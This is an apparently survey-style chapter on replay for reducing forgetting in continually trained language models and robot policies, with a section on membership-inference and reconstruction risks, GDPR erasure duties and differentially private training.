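When a change occurs, the trainer usually can't know whether it will last. Yang and colleagues' selection rule doesn't solve this problem, because it works from the robot's completed record. Where storage is cheap and the trainer may lawfully keep the data, a safer course is to keep suspect examples but stop replaying them. The trainer can then replay them again if the earlier conditions return.

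## Replay in language models and robots

A language model's replay memory is usually a sample of the text it was first trained on. The developer often still has that text on disk, so choosing what to store matters less than it did for a 100-slot image memory. The limit is training computation, because each old token in a batch either replaces a new one or lengthens the run. Developers therefore describe replay by its share of the training tokens.

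### What a replay share costs

Suppose a model has trained on 100 billion tokens, and 100 billion tokens of new text arrive. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* to explain compute-equivalent replay. The second stage always processes 100 billion tokens, so replayed text displaces new text. The last column of the table shows how long the stage would be if the developer added replay and kept all the new text.

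| Replay share | New tokens | Replayed tokens | Total if all new text is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 billion | 0 | 100 billion |
| 5% | 95 billion | 5 billion | 105 billion |
| 25% | 75 billion | 25 billion | 133 billion |

Even at 25% replay, the language model sees each replayed passage only once more, whereas a model trained with a small image memory may see each stored image a hundred times. Overfitting to the replayed examples is therefore much less of a concern for the language model.

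Storage costs very little compared with training. At four bytes per token, all 100 billion old tokens take up 400 GB, which costs $8 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the second stage for a model with 10 billion weights would take one A100 processor about 13,000 hours at 40% of its top speed. At $3.67 an hour, that costs about $49,000, including about $2,400 for a 5% replay share. The objection that storing inputs is impractical is therefore weak for text that a developer may lawfully keep.

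### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains a model further on its original task, predicting the next token, using a large new collection of text. Ibrahim and colleagues began with models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English collection from 2020. They continued training on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection with similar sources, or about 200 billion tokens of German web pages. They replayed 5% old text with SlimPajama and 25% with the German pages.

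On average, the resulting models had about the same loss and test scores as models trained from scratch on both collections. This was true of models with 405 million weights when the new collection was English and when it was German, and of models with 10 billion weights when it was English. Training from scratch on the two English collections takes 600 billion tokens, while continuing from an existing model takes 300 billion. With German as the new collection, training from scratch takes about 500 billion tokens and continuing takes about 200 billion.

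Ibrahim and colleagues combined replay with a change in the learning rate. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of pretraining, and a model that continues training at the low rate forgets little but learns German poorly. Raising the rate again improved learning but increased forgetting, which replay then limited. Ibrahim and colleagues don't recommend one share of replayed data for every case. They suggest short trial runs, because the differences between shares appear early in training.

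Replay does not make up for introducing a subject late in training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares continued pretraining on specialised text with mixing that text into pretraining from the start. Early mixing did better at every replay setting, and its advantage was largest for subjects that were rare in the original data. Hess and colleagues found a similar benefit in image networks when different data were available in the same period of training.

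### Eleven years of web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested replay on 114 monthly collections of English web pages, dated from May 2013 to July 2024. Their main model has 3 billion weights and trained on 440 billion tokens in the main runs. The first month supplied 110 billion tokens, and the other 330 billion were split equally among the 113 later months, about 2.9 billion each.

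One of the two replay rules compared gives half of each month's tokens to new text and divides the other half equally among all earlier months. The other gives every month so far an equal share, so the new month's share shrinks to below 1% by the end.

The table compares the results with those of a model trained from scratch on all 114 months. Each figure is the difference in log perplexity from that reference model. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text worse, so 0.01 means about 1% worse than the reference model and a negative figure means better. The last column is for a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years.

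| Test text | No replay | Half old text | Equal share per month | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, older months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.003 |
| Web pages, current month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Web pages, future months | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| Maths questions, current | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation, current | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
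| Stack Overflow, current | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation, current | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |

On general web pages, training on a mix of half old and half new text lowered perplexity on older months by about 7% but raised it on the current month by about 2%. When Li and colleagues also shortened the training steps from month to month, the combination matched periodic retraining on older pages and beat it on current and future ones, using 62% fewer training tokens.

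Replaying old text hindered learning about subjects that change quickly. Much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016. Replay in equal shares made perplexity on PyTorch's current documentation about 13% higher than with no replay. It also made predictions worse on the documentation of earlier versions, so the extra old text did not help retention here. Replay did the same kind of harm on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, but to a lesser degree.

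The useful text for maths questions and for NumPy, an older programming library, was concentrated in the earlier collections, and replay improved even the current scores. Facts from Wikipedia needed little replay. Even without it, the model often performed best on a month's facts years after training on that month's pages, probably because later pages repeated those facts.

These results give the third criticism some support. A model that gives every past month equal weight imitates training on a fixed dataset, and it does worse on PyTorch and Stack Overflow as a result. But replay also leaves less room for new text, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm comes from outdated text and how much from seeing less new text. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to the training documents, which might let a model learn old and new versions of a fact without confusing them. They also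 suggest adjusting the replay share during training.

### Letting the model's losses set the share

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, adjust the share at every step. Their method draws twice as many candidate passages as it needs, half of them old and half new, and scores each one:

- An old passage's score is its current loss minus its loss under the original model, which measures how much the model has forgotten.
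- A new passage's score is its current loss minus its loss under a specialist model trained only on the new text, which measures how much is left to learn.

The model then trains on the candidates with the highest scores. At the start it has forgotten nothing, so it trains almost entirely on new text. Replay increases as the losses on old passages rise.

They tested this on legal and German text with Nemotron-Nano-12B, a 12-billion-weight model from Nvidia whose original training data they could use. On legal text, the method learned as much as training with a fixed 10% replay share, while the loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. On German text, it settled at an average replay share of 24%. It replayed more of the kinds of text that the model would otherwise have forgotten most, whereas a fixed share reduced forgetting by a similar amount across all kinds.

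The comparison equalises the number of training tokens but not the total computation. Prabhu and colleagues assumed that, for image networks, scoring an example takes a third as much computation as training on it. If the same ratio holds for text, scoring two candidate passages for each one used adds two-thirds to the computation in a training step. The developer must also train the specialist model. In the image experiments with fixed compute budgets, methods that used this much computation for selection did worse than plain replay. The extra computation may still be worthwhile for a developer who would otherwise make several full training runs to find a good fixed share.

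The score for old text also relies on the original model's predictions being worth keeping. If the new text reports that a law has changed, the loss on passages stating the old law should rise, and the method would replay those passages. MIR, the image method that replays the stored examples whose loss the next update would raise most, has the same weakness.

### Adding a little old text to fine-tuning

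Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a much smaller dataset, such as a company's internal documents, and much smaller replay shares seem to be enough for it. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on text from 12 domains, including scientific papers, emails and computer code. They replayed original pretraining text as 0% to 5% of the training mix and measured how much the loss on that kind of text rose.

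The final pretraining loss closely followed the formula

L = L₀ + A · D^β / [(1 + B · p) · N]^α + E

where L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the number of weights and p the replay share. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain. Because p appears next to N, replay reduces forgetting by as much as a larger model would. For scientific papers B is 544, so a 1% share has the same effect in this formula as multiplying the number of weights by 6.4.

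With 30 million tokens of papers and no replay, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. Replaying 1% reduces these rises to about 0.22 and 0.07. By this formula, 1% replay greatly reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it, although Bethune and colleagues write that it "prevents the model from forgetting". With the fitted constants, 1% removes about half of the middle term for Wikipedia and 96% for mathematics exercises, while the small constant E remains in every domain.

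The added text had little effect on how well the models learned the new domain. When fine-tuning data was scarce, a small share of added text even helped, because it reduced overfitting. The best share depended on the domain and the model's size, and too large a share left the model with too little training on the new text.

A 1% share of replayed examples may not be enough for continued pretraining. Bethune and colleagues used short training steps and stopped when performance on the new domain was best, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues trained on hundreds of billions of new tokens with longer steps.

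A low pretraining loss also doesn't show that a chat model still refuses harmful requests. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned models that had no safety training to lose, and ordinary web text contains few examples of a model refusing anything. Replay might protect refusals too, but the developer would presumably have to mix in examples from the safety training and measure the refusal rate before and after fine-tuning.

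### When the original data is unavailable

Some developers have disclosed how much old text they replay. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek continued training its V2 model on 6 trillion tokens with a 30% replay share, or 1.8 trillion replayed tokens. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its general language ability. Glorioso and co-workers used a 60% replay share in a final stage of 50 billion tokens of high-quality text. These examples show that developers use replay at scale, but not that these shares were the best ones, because a single successful run doesn't show what would have happened with less old text.

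Outsiders who want to adapt a model often can't replay its training data, because the developer has released the weights but kept the data private. Thede and colleagues faced this problem with Qwen3.5, a family of models from Alibaba. They replayed Nemotron's training data instead, assuming that two general-purpose models learn from broadly similar text.

The substitute worked fairly well. On legal text with the 9-billion-weight Qwen model, Thede and colleagues' method matched a fixed 10% replay share in learning, and the rise in general loss fell from 0.075 to 0.031. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, it reduced forgetting by 60% compared with no replay. Its advantage over a fixed replay share was smaller on these tests than on the general loss, which they attribute to the mismatch between Nemotron's text and the abilities Qwen had learned from its own data.

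A language model can also generate its own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a model trained on general web text was then trained on mathematical text. Samples it had generated before this second stage could replace real pretraining text as replay data. With either kind of replay text, penalising changes in the model's next-token probabilities worked best, and ordinary training on the text was only slightly worse.

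In a modern form of Robins's pseudorehearsal, a language model generates substitutes for stored examples. Unlike an image classifier, it needs no second network to do this. But it can only generate what it has learned, and rare facts may seldom appear in its samples.

### Google's sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Google researchers that combines generated text with extra weights. The model takes in new information while "awake", then trains on text it generates itself during "sleep", when it receives little or no new input. Google Research also described the method in an October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*.

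Some parts of the network change often and others rarely. Before an update overwrites a fast-changing part, the method tries to move what that part has learned into a slower one:

1. It calculates the coming update without applying it.
2. It unlocks a small set of new weights in the slower part.
3. The network in its old state generates text. Training adjusts only the new weights, so that the updated network makes similar predictions and can continue the generated passages in a similar way.
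4. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleep periods added to the faster part.

In a second stage, called dreaming, the model generates new text from a passage in its prompt. The method fine-tunes separate copies of the model on the most promising of these texts, then rewards the model for generating text that improved a copy's performance.

The framework therefore replays generated material instead of stored inputs. It still needs some of the original text temporarily, because the prompt must include the source passage during dreaming.

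To test how well the method teaches new facts, Behrouz and colleagues trained a model on 200 passages and then asked it questions about them without showing the passages again. The model answered 46.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.2% without dreaming and 31.9% before any training on the passages. SEAL, an earlier method that also trains on self-generated text, reached 43.2%. They also tested retention by training models to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model with three consolidation stages nearly matched its scores from learning each language separately.

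It is harder to tell how much of the retention comes from replaying generated text, because the method also adds weights and freezes the existing ones while the new ones train, which limits forgetting by itself. In the class-incremental tests, Behrouz and colleagues compared the method with a penalty on changes to important weights and with methods that learn from the prompt, but not with replay of stored examples. The results show that a model can retain a good deal without permanently storing inputs, but not that generated text works as well as stored text.

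### Robots that learn one task after another

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested one on real robot arms. The model had 2.7 billion weights and had already been trained on large collections of robot data. Five tasks used one arm: stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. The other five used two arms and included folding a T-shirt and putting bread in a pot.

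For each one-arm task, human operators recorded 500 demonstrations. The replay memory held 100 demonstrations, or 20% of one task's recordings, split equally among the earlier tasks. When the robot learned the fifth task, the memory held 25 demonstrations from each of the previous four. Each batch had a 20% chance of coming entirely from the memory, and otherwise came entirely from the current task. On average, this gives old examples the same weight as they would have if they made up 20% of every batch.

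The table shows average final scores out of 100. The scores include partial credit for steps such as grasping the cup without hanging it, so they are not success rates.

| Training | One-arm tasks | Two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One task after another, no replay | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |

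Without replay, the robot lost most of its ability on earlier one-arm tasks. Its scores on them fell by an average of 81 points after it had learned them. With replay, the scores rose by 1.5 points. A much smaller memory, with space for only ten demonstrations, worked nearly as well, and scores rose by 0.25 points. With one demonstration per earlier task, scores fell by about nine points.

Replay also beat joint training with the same number of training steps, but on the one-arm tasks most of this advantage came from a single task. On pressing the button, replay scored 100 and joint training scored 33.3. On the other four tasks, replay averaged 96.5 and joint training averaged 94.9. With two arms, replay was ahead on every task. All runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across seeds.

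The replay share mattered more than the size of the memory. Scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points with a 5% share and rose by almost nine with a 50% share, although the robot then learned new tasks less well. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks in a sequence of ten, a 20% share no longer protected the two-arm skills. They suggest that training on one-arm tasks suppresses the movements of the idle arm. Raising the share to 30% and replaying two-arm examples twice as often reduced the average drop in scores on earlier tasks to 2.7 points.

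Replayed robot data also needs a consistent scale for movements, because if the scale changes between tasks, the same number stands for a different movement. Zhu and colleagues got the best results when they set the scale on the first task and kept it.

The demonstrations took little storage space. All 4,000 took up 35 GB, so 100 would take about 0.9 GB, less than the model.

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) measured full success on ten simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Their model started at 59.8%. They then collected new demonstrations for five tasks that were difficult for it, starting each demonstration from a point where a separate program predicted that the robot would need help. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts after training on these demonstrations.

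| Training | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new demonstrations | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 28.4 | 0.4 | 56.4 |
| New data only, very short steps | 62.8 | 34.4 | 91.2 |
| New data only, penalty on changes to important weights | 61.4 | 32.0 | 90.8 |
| New data with all the old data | 72.4 | 49.2 | 95.6 |

Training on the new demonstrations alone nearly destroyed the skills they were meant to improve, probably because the demonstrations began partway through a task and showed little about how to start it. Short steps and the weight penalty prevented most of the damage but also limited what the model learned.

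Replay was better on both counts, but Karli and Fitzgerald used the complete old dataset, so this result doesn't show how replay performs with a fixed memory budget. The model trained with replay also used a newly calculated movement scale, while the models trained on new data alone kept the old one, so replay may not account for the whole difference. Replay was also not enough by itself to improve the model, which reached only 60.2% when trained with replay on the same number of demonstrations recorded from the start of each task.

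### Whether forgetting is still the main problem

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers focused on the wrong problem, because networks often keep old knowledge in their earlier layers when their answers get worse, and retraining the output layer can recover much of it. Larger and pretrained models also forget less. Language models are trained in several stages on very different data, which the essay argues could not work if each stage erased the one before. It concludes that interference is much reduced, though not eliminated, and that the weaker point is transfer, the use of old knowledge to learn new things faster.

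Some of the evidence fits this well. When Hess and colleagues trained a new classifier on the features of their image networks, forgetting was only 2 to 6 points. The formula from Bethune and colleagues predicts much less forgetting in larger models. In the robot experiment, one demonstration per earlier task prevented most of the loss, which suggests that a little replay was enough to maintain the skills.

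Scale and pretraining do not make replay unnecessary, however. In the shorter TiC-LM runs without replay, going from 1 billion to 3 billion weights reduced the excess loss on older web pages only from 0.079 to 0.072. When half the training text was replayed from older data, the excess loss fell to 0.028 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger one. The robot model, though large and pretrained, lost most of its earlier skills without replay.

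DeepSeek's continued training also weakens the argument from successful training pipelines. It included 30% old text, so its success is partly evidence for replay. Other companies may also replay old text without publishing how much, but this is an inference. We can't tell from a working final model whether its developer replayed old data or found it unnecessary.

The essay's point about transfer is stronger. In the one-arm experiment with replay, the robot's score on each new task, measured just after learning it, averaged 11.4 points higher than that of a model trained on that task alone. Without replay, the gain was 11.6 points, so earlier training helped the robot learn the next task whether or not it later forgot the earlier ones. On the two-arm tasks, the gains were 9.6 points with replay and 6.4 without, so keeping the old skills may have helped somewhat there.

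## Privacy attacks and data protection law

Replaying photographs of landmarks raises few privacy questions, but replaying messages, medical scans or the movement data that concerned Azghan and colleagues exposes people in two ways. Anyone who gets into the replay memory can read the stored examples. Someone who has only the trained model may be able to work out what it trained on, and this is probably easier if it trained on the same examples many times.

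The memory is the more obvious target. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of methods for training one model across many devices, compares three common remedies for forgetting and finds that only replay adds a new vulnerability. It also finds few defences against leaks from the memory. Encryption protects the stored examples if the disk is stolen, but the trainer still has to decrypt an example each time it enters a batch.

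### What an attacker can learn from a model

Membership inference means determining whether a model was trained on a particular example. The answer alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on scans from a cancer clinic, showing that someone's scan was among them reveals that the person was a patient there.

The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the example and guesses "member" if the loss is low. This is crude because a model has a low loss on easy examples whether or not it trained on them. Stronger attacks set a separate threshold for each example by comparing models that trained on it with models that didn't (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*).

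An attack's success rate means little without its false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags as members. Suppose a training set includes 100 out of 10,000 people, and an attack finds 60 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 495 non-members, so only 11% of the people it flags are members. With a rate of 0.1%, it flags about 10 non-members, so 86% of the people it flags are members. Researchers therefore usually report how many members an attack finds at a low false-positive rate, according to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025).

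Reconstruction recovers the example itself. A very simple model shows how weights can contain training data. If the model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the gradient of its loss on a picture x is always a multiple of x. If the weights start at zero and the trainer uses only this picture, they end at

w = c · x

for some number c, which is a scaled copy of the picture. With many pictures, the weights are a weighted sum of them all, which is much harder to separate. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but in 2022 Haim and co-workers reconstructed many training pictures from the weights of small image classifiers. A language model can leak more directly, by repeating text it has memorised.

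Attacks work better on examples that the model saw often and recently. Jagielski and colleagues inserted unusual examples into training, stopped using them, and attacked the model as training continued. On ImageNet, when the model had seen the examples ten times, the attack's "member" guesses stayed at least 70% correct for about 20,000 more steps. When it had seen them once, accuracy on those guesses fell below 70% within 200 steps. In a speech recognition model, secret phrases used 20 times in training became about 330 times harder to guess within 10,000 steps.

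Training on a long stream therefore gives some protection to people whose data came early. Replay probably removes this protection for people whose examples are in the memory, because the model keeps training on them. Jagielski and colleagues did not test replay, so this is an inference from their results. They also found that models forgot examples more slowly if the training step size was reduced soon after the examples were seen. Buzzega and colleagues reduce the step size to preserve accuracy, which might therefore preserve private details too.

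### Measured leakage with and without replay

Few studies compare the same model's leakage with and without replay. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Decoupling Knowledge and Privacy*. They invented 192 users with email addresses and put 96 of the addresses into the training data for three writing tasks, such as replying in a dialogue or describing a table. Each appeared in 18 training answers per task. A language model with 1.5 billion weights learned the tasks one after another.

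The researchers then asked the model for the addresses in different ways, such as rephrasing a request or supplying part of the address. They generated 32 answers to each question and counted a success if any answer contained the complete address. They counted a partial recovery if an answer contained everything before or everything after the @ sign.

| Training | Final task score | Complete address (%) | Partial address (%) |
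|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.586 | 21.4 | 30.6 |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 0.615 | 28.7 | 38.9 |
| Replay | 0.694 | 59.8 | 67.9 |
| Replay with noise added to the input | 0.702 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Replay with differentially private training | 0.072 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SPARK | 0.715 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Replay improved the task score but nearly tripled the recovery of complete addresses. The model without replay still revealed addresses in response to a fifth of the questions. Noise in the input made the leak worse in this test, so noise does not always protect privacy.

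SPARK, Wen and colleagues' proposed method, corrects the model after each task. It lowers the probability of the address tokens and uses a frozen copy of the model to preserve its other predictions. Someone must first mark the sensitive text. The method also assumes that the replay memory is secure, so it addresses only leakage through the model.

The comparison has several limitations. The same addresses recur in all three tasks, so even the model without replay was trained on every address in its final task. If people's data appeared only once in the stream, that model would have more time to forget them, and replay might make a larger difference. Some of the measured difference may also come from general forgetting, because a model that no longer responds properly in an earlier task's setting outputs fewer addresses there. The 96 users outside the training data could be used to check for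 lucky guesses, but the main results give recovery rates only for users inside it, so they don't include a false-positive rate.

Kozal and colleagues provide indirect evidence for images. They tracked a network's accuracy on the unusual training pictures that networks tend to memorise. Accuracy stayed high when all past data was available for replay, but fell sharply within two tasks when the memory held only 500 examples. It also fell with distillation and no stored pictures, but not straight to zero, and they suggest that a trace of the pictures remained. This is weak evidence of a privacy leak, because a correct answer doesn't prove that the network remembers the picture. In another of their tests, a new classifier recognised many such pictures using features from a network that was training on other tasks.

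### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable living person. A stored photograph of a recognisable face is personal data, while an anonymous handwritten 2 generally isn't. Three of its rules affect replay directly:

- Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what is necessary for the stated purpose. A developer has to justify both the kind and the number of examples in the memory.
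- Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. It allows longer storage solely for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, with safeguards. An endless stream doesn't by itself justify endless storage.
- The right to erasure, in Article 17, applies when, for example, the data are no longer necessary, or a person withdraws consent and the developer has no other legal ground. There are exceptions, including one for research that erasure would seriously impair.

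In *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024) warn that keeping unprotected data from task to task over long periods can violate the first two rules. They therefore discard all training examples at the end of each task.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters whether a trained model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, asks authorities to judge each case and not to treat a model as anonymous merely because it consists of numbers. For a model to count as anonymous, the probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it must be insignificant, and so must the probability that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.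 Authorities consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Resistance to membership inference and reconstruction is part of the evidence.

The language model that Wen and colleagues trained with ordinary replay would clearly fail this test if its users were real. Even if a model passes, recognisable photographs in the memory remain personal data, and the developer must have a legal ground for keeping them.

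In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Among other things, the proposal would narrow the definition of personal data and state more explicitly when developers may rely on their legitimate interests to train AI. It would leave data minimisation and storage limitation in place. Such a proposal becomes law only once the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, possibly with changes, so developers should check the text in force.

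### Following one erasure request

Suppose a user of a skin-checking app consented to the company training a model on her photograph, but now withdraws her consent and asks for erasure. The company has trained on 10,000 photographs and keeps 100 of them in a reservoir. It normally has one month to respond to her request.

The company first has to find out whether the memory contains her photograph. The chance is only 1%, but the company can't check unless it has recorded whose photograph is in each slot. If hers is there, the company deletes it, along with its backups and anything computed from it, such as the scores that Dark Experience Replay stores beside each input.

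Deleting one of the 100 stored photographs leaves an empty slot. The remaining 99 are still a fair random sample of the other 9,999 photographs, but the usual reservoir rule puts the next photograph straight into the empty slot, although its chance of being stored should be about 1%. One deletion has little effect, but many would bias the memory towards recent users. The company can avoid this by reducing the memory to 99 slots and continuing from a count of 9,999.

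Erasure is a worse problem for a ring buffer that holds one photograph per skin condition. If a condition no longer appears in the stream, erasing its only photograph removes the condition from replay. The company would then need another user's consent to store a replacement.

Her photograph's effect on the model's weights is harder to remove. The cleanest method is to train a new model without it, but this requires the other 9,999 photographs, and the company has kept only 99. Storing less data makes it easier to comply with data minimisation but harder to undo the effect of one person's data on the model. Training a new model on only the 99 would remove her influence completely but make the model much less accurate.

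The company could also stop replaying the photograph and let further training weaken its trace in the model. Experiments by Jagielski and colleagues suggest that this often works against the attacks they used, though more slowly for repeated examples, and it offers no guarantee. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining. *When language models remember too much*, RC Trust's report on a 2026 talk by the language technology researcher Ivan Habernal, says that unlearning can work but may also change the model's behaviour elsewhere, including its safety.

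A model that no longer gives information when asked may still retain it. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned names paired with email addresses and then trained on unrelated text. Fine-tuning these models on their own generated answers raised recovery of the original addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points. The same changes produced no gain in a matched model that had never trained on the addresses, so the fine-tuning wasn't just teaching the models to guess better. Recovery was much weaker after explicit unlearning. SPARK hides answers, which doesn't establish that the information is gone, and Wen and colleagues do not present their method as certified erasure.

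Releasing a corrected model creates another risk if someone still has the old one. *Updates-Leak* (2019) investigates how changes in a model's answers can reveal the data used for an update, and Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) use several versions of a model to strengthen membership inference. Comparing the versions before and after an erasure might similarly reveal whose data the company removed.

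The company's duty to act on the weights depends largely on whether the model is anonymous by the Board's test. The GDPR no longer applies to the model if it is anonymous, but otherwise deleting the stored photograph may not be enough. Withdrawing consent does not make the earlier training unlawful, but the company needs a legal ground to keep using a model that still contains the user's personal data.

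### Whether a small memory protects privacy

In their 2023 study of compute budgets, Prabhu and colleagues reject privacy as a reason for testing replay with a small memory, though researchers often give it. If a law or company policy forbids keeping data after a certain date, storing even a few examples breaks the rule, however the learning algorithm selects them. Even if the memory held only permitted examples, the model could retain information about the rest, as the reconstructions by Haim and co-workers suggest. Prabhu and colleagues add that privacy may require forgetting, which continual learning tries to prevent.

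*ACIL* describes a class-incremental method that protects privacy by not storing past data and gives results identical to those of joint training. Storing no past data removes the risk that stored examples will be stolen, but an attacker who has only the final classifier would still learn just as much from it as from a jointly trained one.

The argument is decisive against a total ban on keeping data, but many legal duties depend on how much is kept. Under data minimisation, a developer who can reach the required accuracy with 500 recordings will struggle to justify keeping 500,000, so the advice to store everything because storage is cheap doesn't apply to personal data. But if more examples would make a medical model much safer, a larger memory might be necessary for its purpose.

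Consent is also easier to get when the memory holds fewer people's data. A developer might find 100 volunteers who agree to long-term storage, but would probably be unable to get agreement from everyone whose data appears in the stream. Even if the memory held only the volunteers' examples, the developer would still need a legal ground for training on everyone else's data. Volunteers may also differ from other users, so replaying their examples could preserve the model's accuracy less well for people unlike them.

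A smaller memory also exposes fewer people if someone steals it, but it may increase the risk for each person whose data it holds. If the total number of replays stays the same, cutting the memory to a tenth of its size means ten times as many replays per slot, and repetition makes membership inference easier.

### Features and generated examples

Storing features instead of a photograph prevents casual viewing, but it does not make the data anonymous, because the features must retain enough detail to distinguish one example from another. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, a photograph already in the memory has a distance of zero from its own entry. If the system reveals these distances, anyone with a copy of the photograph can check whether it is stored.

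The nearest-neighbour method makes erasure requests easier to meet because its main network never trains on the stream, so deleting a stored example removes its influence on later predictions without retraining. The exception is any example used to train the small second network, which Prabhu, Cai and colleagues trained on an early part of the stream. Accuracy need not suffer if the fixed features suit the new data.

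Replaying generated examples avoids permanently storing real inputs, but the generator was trained on those inputs and may reproduce them. A better generator can improve accuracy without improving privacy. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* makes this point about one method that generates high-quality data and may need separate protection against attacks that reconstruct the original inputs.

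The loss in accuracy depends on how well the generator imitates the data, and Krawczyk and Gepperth found a much larger loss for photographs than for digits. In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026), replaying sequences of experience from a learned simulator reduced forgetting almost as much as replaying real ones. The forgetting score was 2.02 with generated sequences, 1.90 with real ones and 4.23 without replay.

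*Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2026) avoids a separate generator by altering pictures from the new task to stand in for old ones. This leaves no old pictures to steal, but the model that learned from them still exists. Other methods replay public data similar to the old data, but *Curation Leaks* shows that a model trained only on public data can still leak private information if private data guided the choice of public examples.

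### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single example. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of these gradients.

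The same inequality limits membership inference. An attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, an attack can find at most 0.27% of members when ε is 1 and about 15% when ε is 5. When ε is 8, the guarantee hardly restricts the attack, although real attacks may find far fewer members than the limit allows.

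Replay weakens the privacy guarantee because it reuses examples. Suppose each of ten tasks uses differentially private training with ε = 1. If each person's data appear in only one task, as Tobaben and colleagues assume in their experiments, everyone keeps the guarantee of ε = 1. But if an example from the first task is replayed in all nine later tasks, it is used in ten rounds of training, and adding their ε values gives a total of 10. More careful accounting can give a lower total, but each reuse of the raw example still adds to it.

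A trainer who adds noise to a summary of the data once can replay examples generated from it any number of times with no further loss of privacy. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* tested this with a summary of 600 samples and ε = 8. The noise barely changed the summary, and a membership attack did no better than chance. The method fails with few samples, because each person then has a large effect on the summary, and the noise needed to hide that effect makes the summary useless.

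Any later training on private data adds its own privacy loss. *Canonicalized Stable-List Replay for Private Federated Continual Learning over Language-Model Embeddings* (2026) reports an ε for its replay summaries alone and notes that a complete system must add the privacy loss from training. A single reported ε can therefore leave out part of the risk.

*Lifelong DP* (2022) avoids accumulating privacy loss in another way. It keeps fixed, separate datasets in the memory and adds noise to the training objective, so training can run for any number of steps without further privacy loss. The guarantee covers the trained model, but Tobaben and colleagues point out that the memory still holds unprotected data. The guarantee does not protect that data if someone steals the memory.

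Private training can greatly reduce accuracy. In the email experiment, DP-SGD stopped the leak but left the model almost useless. On a series of text classification tasks, it cut replay's accuracy from 81.5% to 63.3%. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that differential privacy could reduce leakage, but its results were unstable and sensitive to the training settings.

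A good pretrained network reduces the accuracy lost to privacy noise. Tobaben and colleagues used one to turn each picture into a feature vector of length 1, then added up the vectors in each class and added noise to the total. Their classifier assigns a new picture to the class whose total points in the direction most similar to the picture's own vector. They also tested a method that trains a small set of extra weights for each task. Neither method stored past examples, but both were more accurate than an earlier private method with a replay memory on CIFAR-100 and a second image dataset, at ε = 1 and ε = 8. Adding up fixed features works less well when the new pictures differ greatly from those used in pretraining.

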